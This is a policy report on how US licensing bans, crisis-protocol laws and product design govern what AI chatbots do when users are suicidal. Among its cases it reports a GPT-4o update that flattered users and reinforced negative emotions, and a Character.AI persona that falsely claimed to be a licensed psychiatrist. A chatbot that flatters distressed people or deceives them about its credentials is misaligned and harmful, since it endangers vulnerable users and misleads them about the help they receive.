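# How licensing, medical device, liability and payment rules affect what AI chatbots do in a mental health crisis

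## How chatbots respond to a person in crisis, and what a rule can change

Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer in ordinary language on almost any subject, and some people use them to talk about suicidal thoughts. In most products, no employee reads those messages as they arrive. The company that runs the chatbot therefore decides in advance whether the reply gives a crisis line number, whether the conversation continues, and whether a person is alerted. *Crisis behaviour* means what a chatbot product does when a user shows signs of suicidal thinking, self-harm, psychosis or another acute danger.

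No single law in the United States governs how chatbots respond to a person in crisis. States license therapists, and some now forbid AI therapy or specify how chatbots must respond to suicidal users. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software, courts hear suits from bereaved families, and Medicare and private insurers decide what they will pay for. Each of these can be a *lever*, meaning a rule, payment or threat of loss that gives a developer a reason to change what its chatbot does in a crisis. Companies also write voluntary policies for their own models and can change them without anyone's permission. A lever's effect depends on the kind of product it reaches and on which part of that product produces the behaviour.

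### Four kinds of product

A *general-purpose assistant*, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, handles any subject, and its maker does not sell it for medical use. This is by far the largest class. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users. A *companion chatbot*, such as Replika, is designed to sustain a personal relationship with the user, though each statute defines the class differently. A *wellness app* is a product for stress, mood or self-care whose maker does not claim that it treats a disorder. A *clinical device* is software that its maker offers as treatment, so the FDA regulates it.

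The types of chatbot are not sharply separated. Newsday reported in September 2025 that the chatbot app Earkick had just changed its website's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Its chief executive said the app did not diagnose anyone. The chatbot closest to a clinical device in the same article was Therabot, which a Dartmouth team had tested on people with anxiety, depression or eating disorders and which was not yet widely available.

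General-purpose assistants and companion chatbots respond differently to a person in crisis. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) posed as teenagers dealing with suicidal thoughts, sexual assault or substance use and talked to 25 popular chatbots. General-purpose assistants named a specific source of help in 22 of 30 conversations, compared with 5 of 45 for companion chatbots. The sample is small, and the work dates from the first half of 2025, before New York's and California's rules for companion chatbots took effect.

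One model can also be used in several products. For example, Meta offers a safety filter with its Llama models, but outside developers who build on Llama can choose whether to use it (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026, *AI and Suicide Prevention*). A rule for "the developer" therefore has to specify whether it means the company that made the model or the one that built the product.

### Where crisis behaviour comes from

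A chatbot's response to a person in crisis depends first on how the model was trained. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company takes a base model that has already learned from a large amount of text, trains it further on good answers written by people or other models, and then applies reinforcement learning. In that last step, the model writes replies, reward signals score them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely. If the scores favour replies that point to a crisis line, the model learns to give such replies and tends to do so in any product that uses it.

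Chatbots now routinely refer users to outside help. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models from eight companies in 2,550 scripted conversations, without the instructions that a finished product would add. The models recommended outside help in every conversation, and in 99.7% of conversations they did so in the first reply. The scripted user then declined up to ten times. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped the recommendation after a mean of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash kept making it through a mean of 9.94. In all five model lines where the researchers could compare two versions, the newer one stopped after fewer refusals.

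The Claude models asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply to a refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash hardly ever asked once the user had changed the subject. It is not clear which behaved better, because nobody has tested which approach leads more people to get help. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what stood in the way of getting it. These models already refer suicidal users to a crisis line by default, so a legal duty to do so would change little about how they behave. A duty covering replies after the first would force real changes, but clinicians cannot yet say what it should require.

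Changing trained behaviour takes weeks at least. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) measures one set of improvements against the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) dates the release of the retrained default model to 3 October, seven weeks later. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. Some changes that look like product features also need training. In May 2026 OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation into the next. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT itself needed training to use them.

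Training also doesn't reliably produce the behavior a developer wants. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes. The resulting version of GPT-4o flattered people and reinforced negative emotions, even though its pre-launch tests had looked good. Trained behavior can also weaken within a single conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT might correctly give a hotline when a user first mentions suicide but, many messages later, offer an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

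The April episode also shows how quickly a developer can change the other parts. OpenAI finished releasing the faulty update on a Friday. Late on Sunday it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. On Monday it began restoring the previous model, which took about 24 hours, less time than a developer needs to produce a new one.

Several other components sit outside the main model, and developers can adjust them about as quickly, although testing the adjustment properly takes longer.

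*Classifiers* are small models that scan a conversation for signs of risk. Anthropic runs one on Claude.ai that, according to its published protocol, is also meant to pick up fiction about suicide and users who are worried about somebody else. OpenAI uses classifiers to block replies that break its rules. A classifier gives a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the score counts as a flag. The developer can move the threshold by changing one number, but has to retrain the classifier for it to recognise a new kind of signal.

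*Routing* sends the conversation to a different model. In September 2025, OpenAI began sending messages that showed acute distress to its slower reasoning models (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). By October, it was sending many of them to GPT-5 Instant to respond faster (OpenAI, 2025). The head of ChatGPT said the switch is temporary and works message by message (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

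*Banners* show a helpline regardless of what the model writes. Claude's banner links to phone, text and chat services in the user's country, and Anthropic's help page adds a digital safety plan, a short personal plan for getting through a crisis. *Session limits* range from ChatGPT's suggestion of a break after long use to a hard stop that ends the conversation. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that cutting a person off in a crisis may do harm, although a hard stop is easy to program and looks cautious.

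One of these layers can catch what another misses. The wellness app Ash combines a conversational model with a separate classifier that triggers a banner and up to five turns of closer monitoring. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) audited 20,000 of Ash's conversations. Clinicians confirmed that the classifier had missed suicide or self-harm content in 80 of them, but the conversational model had given crisis resources in 77 of those 80. Four of the paper's six authors work for Ash's maker, and all the users had agreed to share their data.

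The last components involve other people, and they cost far more to change because they need staff. Parents who link a teenager's ChatGPT account to their own can receive alerts about acute distress. Since May 2026 adults can nominate a friend or relative, and OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out what follows:

1. The contact has a week to accept the invitation.
2. If the automated system later detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to open the conversation.
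3. A trained reviewer looks at the case. OpenAI aims to do this in under an hour.
4. If the reviewer agrees, the contact receives a short notice without any of the chat.

ChatGPT's crisis feature does nothing for a user who has not set it up. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) found that a new user was not told about it during sign-up, and that it did not work in voice mode. As of early 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a human helper.

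### What a flag is worth

Everything from the banner to the reviewer depends on detection, and detection runs into a problem of arithmetic. OpenAI's estimate is that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (Both rates are assumptions, and fairly generous ones.) Among a million users:

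| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Not at risk | 9,985 | 988,515 | 998,500 |
| All users | 11,335 | 988,665 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 11,335 people flagged, 1,350 (about 12%) are at risk. The share is low because people at risk are rare, not because the classifier is bad. Even though it wrongly flags only 1% of the people who aren't at risk, they outnumber those who are several times over.

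Ash's records also show that the accuracy of flags depends on how common suicide or self-harm content is. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen Ash conversations and found such content in six. An AI judge had flagged eleven, including all six, so 55% of its flags were right. It had wrongly flagged five of the other 594, or 0.84%. At ChatGPT's rate of 0.15%, only about 15% of the flags from a judge with the same error rates would be right. The comparison is rough, since Ash's figure counts conversations and ChatGPT's counts users, but most of the difference comes from who uses the product.

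At the rates in the table, 900 million weekly users would produce 10.2 million flags a week. If a person spent ten minutes reviewing each flag, the work would require about 42,500 full-time employees, and the system would still miss 135,000 people at risk.

Better filtering can make flags much more accurate. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested detectors for risky behaviour by chatbots, such as claiming to have a body. A simple classifier was right in about 66% of its flags, and requiring a second language model to confirm each flag raised that to about 97%. If a second check in the suicide example removed 95% of the false flags and only 5% of the true ones, 72% of the remaining flags would be right. There would still be 1.6 million flags a week, and reviewers would never see the true cases that the second check had removed.

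A rule that requires human escalation therefore has to define escalation, because an unnecessary police visit can do far more harm than an unnecessary banner. Saltz and Leibowicz report that emergency intervention can be dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence, and that some people avoid helplines for fear of an involuntary psychiatric hold. If users learn that a chatbot may call the police, some of those in most danger will presumably stop telling it anything.

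Developers will also respond to the cost by raising the threshold for flagging a conversation. Researchers did this in the Ash audit when clinicians could not keep up with the volume. In the first round, they sent clinicians any conversation that the AI judge had flagged in at least one of four runs and the app's own classifier had missed. Clinicians confirmed 45 of these 276 conversations as real cases. The second round required flags in three of the four runs, and 35 of 68 conversations were real cases. The audit's own checks suggest that the higher threshold missed few real cases. A company with a legal duty to assign staff to each of millions of flags would have the same reason to raise its threshold, and nobody outside the company would know which cases it had stopped catching.

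### Five questions for every lever

Levers as different as a licensing law and an insurance payment become comparable under the same five questions.

1. **Whom does it bind?** It may be the company that trains the model, the one that runs the product, or a clinician who recommends it.
2. **What triggers it?** "Any sign of distress" and "a stated plan" produce very different numbers of flags. Some levers depend on how the maker advertises the product, and no message from a user triggers them at all.
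3. **What crisis behaviour does it require?** A hotline number is cheap and mostly there already. Persistence after a refusal needs new instructions or retraining, and human contact needs staff.
4. **Who can see a breach?** Anyone with programming access can test a model's replies, as Nepal and colleagues did. Thresholds, alerts and review times are visible only inside the company. When NPR asked how many people had set up a trusted contact, OpenAI spoke of "good adoption" and gave no number.
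5. **What does a breach cost?** Lopopolo (2026), in *U.S. states are all over the map*, lists penalties of up to $10,000 per violation in Illinois and $15,000 a day in New York. Damages, a lost market or a lost payment may weigh more.

The questions can be applied to a case in which an adult in Illinois tells a chatbot late at night that they have a plan to end their life.

A general-purpose assistant will almost certainly include a crisis line in its first reply, but its response if the user declines that help depends on the model. ChatGPT may message a friend if the user set up the feature beforehand and is typing rather than speaking. In tests in early 2025, companion chatbots were unlikely to make even a first referral. Among the wellness apps, Ash had blocked users in Illinois by September 2025 and showed people who downloaded it a request to email their legislators. Earkick remained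 available there and had a panic button for calling a loved one if the user had set one up, but it would not have called the police. Of these chatbots, only Therabot, the nearest example of a clinical device, had a person monitor every interaction during its trial and step in when the chatbot's response was harmful.

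## Licensing laws: who may offer therapy

Each US state licenses the people who may work as therapists there. A licensing law reserves a *protected title*, such as "psychologist", for licence holders. It also defines a *scope of practice*, the acts that only licence holders may perform for the public. A *licensing board* checks applicants' training, sets rules of conduct and hears complaints. It can discipline clinicians with penalties from a reprimand to loss of the licence.

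Someone without a licence can break these laws by using a licensed professional's title or by doing the work. In California, an unlicensed person who treats a "physical or mental condition", or advertises treatment for one, can be fined, imprisoned or both (California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, *Mental health professionals*, 2026).

Since 2025, at least eight states have passed laws against chatbots using a professional title such as psychologist, doing the work of a therapist, or both. Which of these a law bans determines which products it covers. A ban on the title alone would cover a chatbot that introduces itself as a psychologist and then chats about films, but not one that takes a user through weeks of exercises for depression while repeating that it is only software.

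### Illinois: two prohibitions for different people

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054), which took effect in August 2025, contains two prohibitions that summaries often merge.

Under Section 20(a), no person or company may "provide, advertise, or otherwise offer therapy or psychotherapy services" to the public in Illinois, with or without AI, unless a licensed professional conducts the services. The Act defines these services as those provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health.

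Section 20(b) binds only licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work such as billing, and for "supplementary support" such as keeping therapy notes or organising referrals. They may not let AI do any of the following:

- make therapeutic decisions independently
- talk directly with clients in "therapeutic communication"
- produce recommendations or treatment plans that the professional has not reviewed and approved
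- "detect emotions or mental states"

The Illinois law is stricter than the requirement for a licensed human in the loop that Lopopolo describes. A therapist who let a chatbot talk to clients would break section 20(b) even if the therapist read every message, because the therapist's review makes only the recommendations and treatment plans legal. An Illinois practice therefore could not offer its clients a chatbot like Therabot, even if staff monitored every exchange as they did in the Dartmouth trial.

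The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support from people with lived experience, and public self-help or educational material that does not "purport to offer" therapy. Its definition of a licensed professional excludes physicians, so section 20(b) does not apply to psychiatrists, and section 20(a), read literally, bars them from offering therapy at all. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended that ban.

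The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the Act. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not specify whether violations are counted per product, per user or per conversation. For an app with 1,000 users in Illinois, the maximum penalty would be $10,000 if counted per product and $10 million if counted per user. The Act contains no *private right of action*, which would let an injured user sue under it.

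### Which laws are bans

Nevada passed its law, AB 406, two months before Illinois. *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists five more states, and *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (MultiState) adds Idaho. The table's entries for all states except Illinois follow the descriptions in these two surveys and in Lopopolo's.

| State | What the law forbids | Status in December 2026 |
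|---|---|---|
| **The service** | | |
| Illinois | Providing, advertising or offering therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it | In force since August 2025 |
| Nevada | Offering a chatbot built to deliver mental health care, or claiming or implying that a chatbot can deliver it | In force; signed June 2025 |
| Vermont | Independent delivery of mental health services by AI | In force since 17 June 2026 |
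| Maine | Therapy by AI without a licensed professional | In force since 29 July 2026 |
| Colorado | AI therapy chatbots, and some uses of AI by licensed therapists | In force since 12 August 2026 |
| Rhode Island | Providing or advertising therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it; AI decisions and treatment plans in licensed practice | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| **Only the claim** | | |
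| Tennessee | Developing or deploying AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| Idaho | AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional | Enacted spring 2026 |

Idaho's entry is the least certain. Lopopolo mentions an Idaho law that protects minors and takes effect in 2027, which may or may not be the same law.

Six states forbid AI chatbots from offering therapy, and five of those laws are in force. The total is at least eight if it includes laws that only forbid claiming to offer therapy. The usual count of seven fits neither definition. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) includes Tennessee but not Idaho, although MultiState describes the two laws in the same terms. MultiState's own map, from April 2026, also includes Utah, which allows therapy chatbots if they disclose that they are software.

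This Tennessee law doesn't prohibit a company from selling a chatbot to treat depression if the company clearly labels it as software, but Illinois prohibits the same product regardless of its label.

Penalties are harder to compare. Nevada's run up to $15,000 per violation. Maine treats unlicensed AI therapy as an unfair trade practice, so consumer protection law applies as well as licensing law. Becker's Behavioral Health gives no penalties for the other four states on its list.

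### Does comforting a suicidal user count as therapy?

Suppose the adult in Illinois with a plan to end their life is talking to ChatGPT. It expresses concern, asks whether they are safe, gives a crisis line number and keeps talking. Whether OpenAI has provided therapy without a licence depends on how broadly the words "diagnose, treat, or improve" are interpreted.

The state could argue that these words cover the reply. "Improve" is broad, and the definition does not require a diagnosis, a fee or an appointment. OpenAI also had clinicians help make ChatGPT better at these conversations, so it would have difficulty claiming that the effect was accidental. The Act also lists offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress as therapeutic communication, which closely describes the reply.

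The better reading is that the reply is not therapy. That list covers only communication "in a clinical or professional setting", and it matters only for section 20(b), which does not bind OpenAI. Whether section 20(a) applies depends on what a service is provided for, and OpenAI provides ChatGPT for almost everything. The wide reading would also mean that the unlicensed volunteers who answer many crisis lines are breaking the law, unless their own experience qualifies them for the peer support exemption.

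OpenAI's position is weaker if the same user asks for an eight-week course of treatment for depression and ChatGPT supplies one. The word "treat" then clearly applies, and the exemption for self-help material may not cover a program that tailors every sentence to one person. Newsday reported that many of the 2025 laws do not cover assistants that are not marketed as therapy. That is probably true in Illinois, although the Act does not explicitly exempt such assistants.

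The Act doesn't specify what a chatbot's developer must do in a crisis. If it affects general-purpose assistants at all, it probably leads them to say less. A company worried about the wide reading could have its model give the crisis line and then drop the subject, since a referral looks less like treatment than an hour of supportive conversation does. The Act would then affect what happens after the referral, where clinicians are least sure what is best.

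### The rule against detecting emotions

Section 20(b)'s ban on detecting "emotions or mental states" could matter more in a crisis than the ban on chatbots. It could cover, for example, a classifier that reads the messages clients send their therapist between sessions and moves any that suggest suicidal intent to the top of the therapist's inbox, even though the software never talks to a client and the therapist decides what to do.

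Suicidal intent is ordinarily understood as a mental state, so the therapist appears to be breaking the law. Reading each flagged message does not change this, because the exception for professional review covers treatment plans, not detection. The Act does allow AI to analyse anonymised data for trends, but the therapist cannot use that data to identify which client to call.

One counter-argument is that software that finds the words "I have a plan" in a client's message is searching text rather than inferring a feeling. That might protect a simple keyword search, but it is less convincing for a modern classifier, which is useful mainly because it detects risk that the client has not spelled out. A cautious therapist facing a possible $10,000 penalty would switch the tool off.

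The rule applies in clinics, where a flag is most likely to be right. In the earlier example, only about 12% of the classifier's flags among ChatGPT's users were right. If 5% of a clinic's 1,000 clients were at risk, the same classifier would flag 45 of the 50 at risk and about 10 of the other 950, so more than 80% of its flags would be right. The clinic also has someone who knows the client and can phone them. The rule doesn't stop OpenAI from running its classifiers on all its users in Illinois, because OpenAI isn't a licensed professional.

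Lopopolo reports that Nevada's law bars school staff from giving an AI tool a student's words and asking it whether the student is in crisis.

Supporters of such rules have reason to worry about missed crises. The California Psychological Association and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists told the state senate that AI tools cannot reliably identify crises or the subtle cues that experienced clinicians notice. A therapist who trusts the tool may stop looking for those cues, and a patient whose message the classifier misses is then worse off than with no classifier. But a legislature could reduce that risk by requiring therapists to keep making their own assessments. Illinois's rule also prevents classifiers from catching crises that a busy therapist would miss.

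### California's veto

California bars AI from posing as a licensed clinician and came close to banning AI therapy itself. According to a California Assembly analysis, AB 489, enacted in 2025, covers any implication that a licensed health professional is providing the advice, including through the use of protected titles. Licensing authorities can act against both the company that develops a system and the one that deploys it. A developer can comply by removing "therapist" from the product and training the model not to claim credentials, without changing how the model behaves in a crisis.

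SB 903, by Senator Steve Padilla, would have gone further. It took its name and much of its wording from the Illinois Act. The April 2026 version would have barred anyone from offering psychotherapy, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducted it. It would also have banned using AI to judge how urgently someone needed care, which would have ruled out the inbox classifier without any need to argue about mental states. The bill would still have let AI talk to clients if the tool complied with health privacy law and fitted FDA guidance on low-risk wellness products or clinical support software. The Illinois Act has no such exception.

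The legislature amended the bill several times. According to *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, the version that passed barred companies from offering or advertising therapy from a companion chatbot. California defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies and can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, so some general-purpose assistants might have qualified.

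California's SB 903 passed the Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate 40 to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, and LegiScan shows no vote to override the veto.

Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, summarises Newsom's reasons. He thought the restrictions were too broad and objected, among other things, to requiring a professional to directly approve the results of routine screening. He invited the legislature to keep working on ways to preserve professional judgement without the full set of requirements. The California Medical Association and the California Hospital Association had made a similar complaint in the spring, arguing that the bill did not distinguish clearly enough between administrative tools, decision support and autonomous systems, so clinicians would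 avoid useful software. *Mental Health Professionals* (2026), from the California Board of Behavioral Sciences, a licensing board, gives the board's position on the July version as "support if amended".

A bill limited to therapy chatbots sold to the public would avoid most of these objections, which concern the tools that clinicians use. The legislature passed SB 903 with one dissenting vote, so it could presumably pass such a bill too.

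California's old law on unlicensed practice still applies, as does AB 489. The day he vetoed SB 903, Newsom also signed AB 1979. According to Nonalgorithmic, AB 1979 bars AI from independently performing functions that the law reserves for licence holders and puts health care chatbots under the state's medical confidentiality law. Much of AB 1979 concerns health facilities, but if its bar on independent AI also covers companies that sell directly to the public, California may have enacted a good part of SB 903.

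### The argument for banning the service

Supporters of the bans make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Therapy is a set of acts, so anything that performs those acts is doing therapy.
2. Licensing protects patients by requiring training, imposing duties and disciplining clinicians who fail in them.
3. Software cannot qualify for a licence, owe a patient a duty or lose its livelihood.
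4. Only licensed people should therefore provide therapy.

Under the Illinois Act, what people call a service matters as well as what they do. A pastor counselling a suicidal parishioner may do nearly everything on the Act's list of therapeutic communication, but the Act exempts the pastor if the counselling is explicitly faith-based and nobody presents it as clinical. This is closer to Tennessee's approach than to a ban on the activities themselves.

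The second premise is true of patients who have a therapist. Padilla's office, arguing for SB 903, noted that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told Newsday that well-designed and supervised chatbots could help people before they reach a crisis, though she did not think such products were on the market yet. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada bills, replied that offering a bot to someone with suicidal thoughts because therapists are scarce is "such a privileged position". He has a point about treatment, but a person in crisis at two in the morning can rarely reach a therapist instead of a chatbot.

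The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which its supporters defend in two ways that do not fit together well. The sponsors of SB 903 stressed that a clinician is accountable for a patient's care and a program cannot be. Mario Treto Jr., who heads the Illinois department that enforces the Act, stressed ability. He told Newsday that therapy takes empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, none of which AI can truly replicate "right now".

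If Illinois bars chatbots from offering therapy because they can't do it well enough, then evidence that they can should change the rule. After eight weeks, Therabot's users had meaningfully milder symptoms than people who did not use it. That comparison doesn't show whether Therabot works as well as a therapist, and Nicholas Jacobson, whose lab leads the research, wants larger studies and more caution across the field. He also pointed out that Illinois gives developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would add a limited research exemption, so developers could gather evidence, but it would not set a standard for what evidence is enough.

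If the problem with therapy chatbots is a lack of accountability, trial results cannot solve it. But it is unclear why the company that makes the chatbot could not be held accountable. A state could require the company to test its chatbot, report harm, carry insurance and withdraw the product when a regulator orders it to. Supporters of the ban can reply that Illinois has no such system for therapy chatbots, and that a ban is safer than nothing until it does. That is a good reason for a temporary ban, but the Illinois Act has no end date.

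Self-interest may also play a part. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025) quotes a statement of the law's aims that includes "protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers. The Act's purpose clause mentions only people who seek therapy. Three of SB 903's four sponsors were associations of mental health professionals or providers, and the fourth was a health workers' union. The argument could still be right, since therapists also know the most about what goes wrong in therapy. But possible self-interest is a reason to examine closely any rules that restrict competitors without evidence about patients.

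A law against providing therapy by chatbot could also be challenged under the First Amendment, because therapy is mostly talk and the law may count as a restriction on speech. A state would answer that it is regulating a professional service and that any effect on speech is incidental. The challenge is much weaker against laws like Tennessee's, because the Constitution does not protect a company that misleads customers about credentials.

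The strongest objection to banning therapy chatbots, at least where crises are concerned, is that users may switch to other products. A ban removes chatbots sold for mental health but leaves ChatGPT and its competitors available. Whether it makes anyone safer depends on where users go instead and how well that product handles a crisis.

### How developers responded

When Ash's maker withdrew from Illinois, it made the substitution argument to its users, complaining that the law had banned apps like Ash while leaving "unregulated chatbots" free to cause harm. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but the audit of Ash's conversations gives the argument some support. Users in Illinois have lost Ash's overlapping safeguards. A current general-purpose assistant would very probably still give them a crisis line, but a companion chatbot might not.

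Earkick's maker at first avoided calling the app's cartoon panda a therapist. After users began writing "therapist" in their reviews, the company adopted the term so that the app would appear in searches. In September 2025, it replaced the term with "self care". The company's chief executive, Karin Andrea Stephan, called the Illinois law "very muddy".

She is right that the law is unclear. The new label helps Earkick claim the exemption for self-help material, but section 20(a) forbids providing therapy as well as advertising it. If the panda chatbot was improving people's mental health under its old description, it presumably still is. Newsday reported no change in how it handles a crisis. The new label may help if users who no longer think they have a counsellor are more willing to look for one, but nobody seems to have tested that.

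In September 2025, when only Illinois and Nevada had bans, other developers told Newsday that they would change nothing until the law was clearer. Waiting has become riskier for developers of national products, who now face five bans, with a sixth taking effect in January. But developers who decide to act can still block a state or rewrite a web page, both of which are far cheaper than retraining a model.

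### Enforcement

The clearest enforcement action came from a state with no AI therapy ban. In May 2026 Pennsylvania's Department of State sued Character.AI, an app where people talk to custom-made characters, for the unlicensed practice of medicine. Lopopolo reports that a state investigator had posed as a patient and met a character named "Emilie". The character presented itself as a psychiatrist in Pennsylvania, gave a licence number that the state says is not valid, and offered to assess whether medication might help.

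The state is relying on its Medical Practice Act, which is much older than chatbots, and wants a court order to stop the company from running its characters as medical providers. At the end of July 2026, Character.AI had until 1 September to respond. The facts suit the state unusually well, because "Emilie" both claimed the title and offered to do an assessment. A chatbot that offered the same assessment while calling itself software would be a harder case, because the court would have to decide whether a company can practise medicine through a program.

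Texas has used consumer-protection law instead. In August 2025 its attorney general, Ken Paxton, began investigating Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio over claims that they market themselves as mental health tools, and demanded internal records. Opening an investigation does not establish a violation, and the attorney general is not a licensing authority. Lopopolo's survey mentions no penalty under the Illinois or Nevada bans, but it covers six states briefly and could have missed a penalty.

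Lopopolo concludes that old licensing laws may be the most effective legal tool, since nearly every state has one and can follow Pennsylvania's example. These laws are quick to use because one investigator with an account can catch a false credential. But the order Pennsylvania wants would not require Character.AI to handle a suicidal user any differently. Its chatbot "Emilie" could stop giving a licence number and discussing medication, but still answer such a user exactly as before.

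## Laws that prescribe a response to suicidal users

A *crisis-protocol law* requires a chatbot's operator to have and follow a procedure for suicidal users. Unlike an AI therapy ban, which restricts who may offer a service, it lets the company offer the service and regulates what the chatbot does in the conversation. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in a single year. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September. All twelve require operators to detect suicidal statements and refer the user to a crisis service. The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

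### New York

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers an "AI companion", which under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* means a system designed to simulate a sustained, human-like relationship by doing all of the following:

- remembering earlier conversations and preferences, to personalise the exchange and keep the user engaged
- asking emotional questions that go beyond a direct response to the user
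- keeping up a dialogue about the user's personal matters

The definition leaves out customer service bots, internal business tools, and systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) sets out the central duty. Nobody may provide an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts or self-harm. At a minimum, the companion must recognise such statements and refer the user to a service such as 988, the national crisis line. The law sets no levels of severity, so a vague remark and a stated plan trigger the same referral. The law also does not define "address", which could mean more than giving a phone number, but companies will be tempted to treat the minimum as the whole duty.

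Users must also see a notice that they are not talking to a human. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires this notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and then at least every three hours as the conversation continues. Companies do not have to publish their protocols or report how often they use them. The New York State Senate's *Enforcement* lets the attorney general seek an injunction and fines of up to $15,000 a day. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, users cannot sue under the law, and the fines go to a suicide prevention fund.

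### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like replies and can meet social needs and sustain a relationship, whatever its maker designed it for. It excludes bots used only for customer service, business operations, research or technical help; video game characters that cannot discuss subjects such as mental health; and simple smart speakers.

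An operator may not let its chatbot talk to anyone unless the operator maintains a protocol for preventing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content". The protocol must include a notice that refers a user who expresses suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. The duty therefore mainly concerns what the chatbot produces. An earlier version, described in a California Legislature analysis, required a protocol for "addressing" what the user had expressed, which was closer to New York's law.

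California's law also leaves a gap by using only the word "maintains", whereas Washington's requires an operator to maintain and implement its protocol. A Californian whose chatbot ignored a sound protocol would have to argue that the company wasn't really maintaining it.

The operator must tell adults that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would mistake it for a human. It must tell users it knows to be minors in any case, and remind them to take a break at least every three hours.

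SB 243 requires more public disclosure than New York's law. Operators must publish details of their protocols. From 1 July 2027, they must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year, and the office will post the data. An earlier version of the bill required outside audits, but legislators replaced them with this self-reporting, so some supporters withdrew their backing.

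The other large difference is SB 243's private right of action, which lets anyone injured by a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees, and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law also leaves every other legal duty in place, so a company cannot defeat a negligence claim just by complying with it.

### California's additions for children

Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026 (WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026)). It keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and most of its duties begin on 1 July 2027. Operators must either determine users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. The text that CalMatters (2026) publishes has the most detailed crisis procedure of any of the California or New York rules:

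1. The chatbot gives a child who needs it a clear referral to a crisis service.
2. If the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm, it must do at least one of two things. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless that would put the child at risk of serious harm, or it can offer the child a quick way to connect directly to 988 or a similar helpline.
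3. If the operator learns from the conversations that a child has died or seriously self-harmed, it must notify a parent where practicable, and it must keep the relevant records for at least three years.

An operator can comply with the second step without contacting a parent, because a direct link to 988 is enough. Parental notice is required only after serious harm. The second step also depends on the operator's own determination, which gives a company some reason not to investigate closely.

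SB 1119 brings back outside audits, but only for children's safety. The first audit is due by 1 January 2029, with another every two years after that, although companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt until 2032. The attorney general receives a summary and can demand the full report for cause. These audits could reveal things that can't be tested from outside the company, such as how it decides that a threat is imminent.

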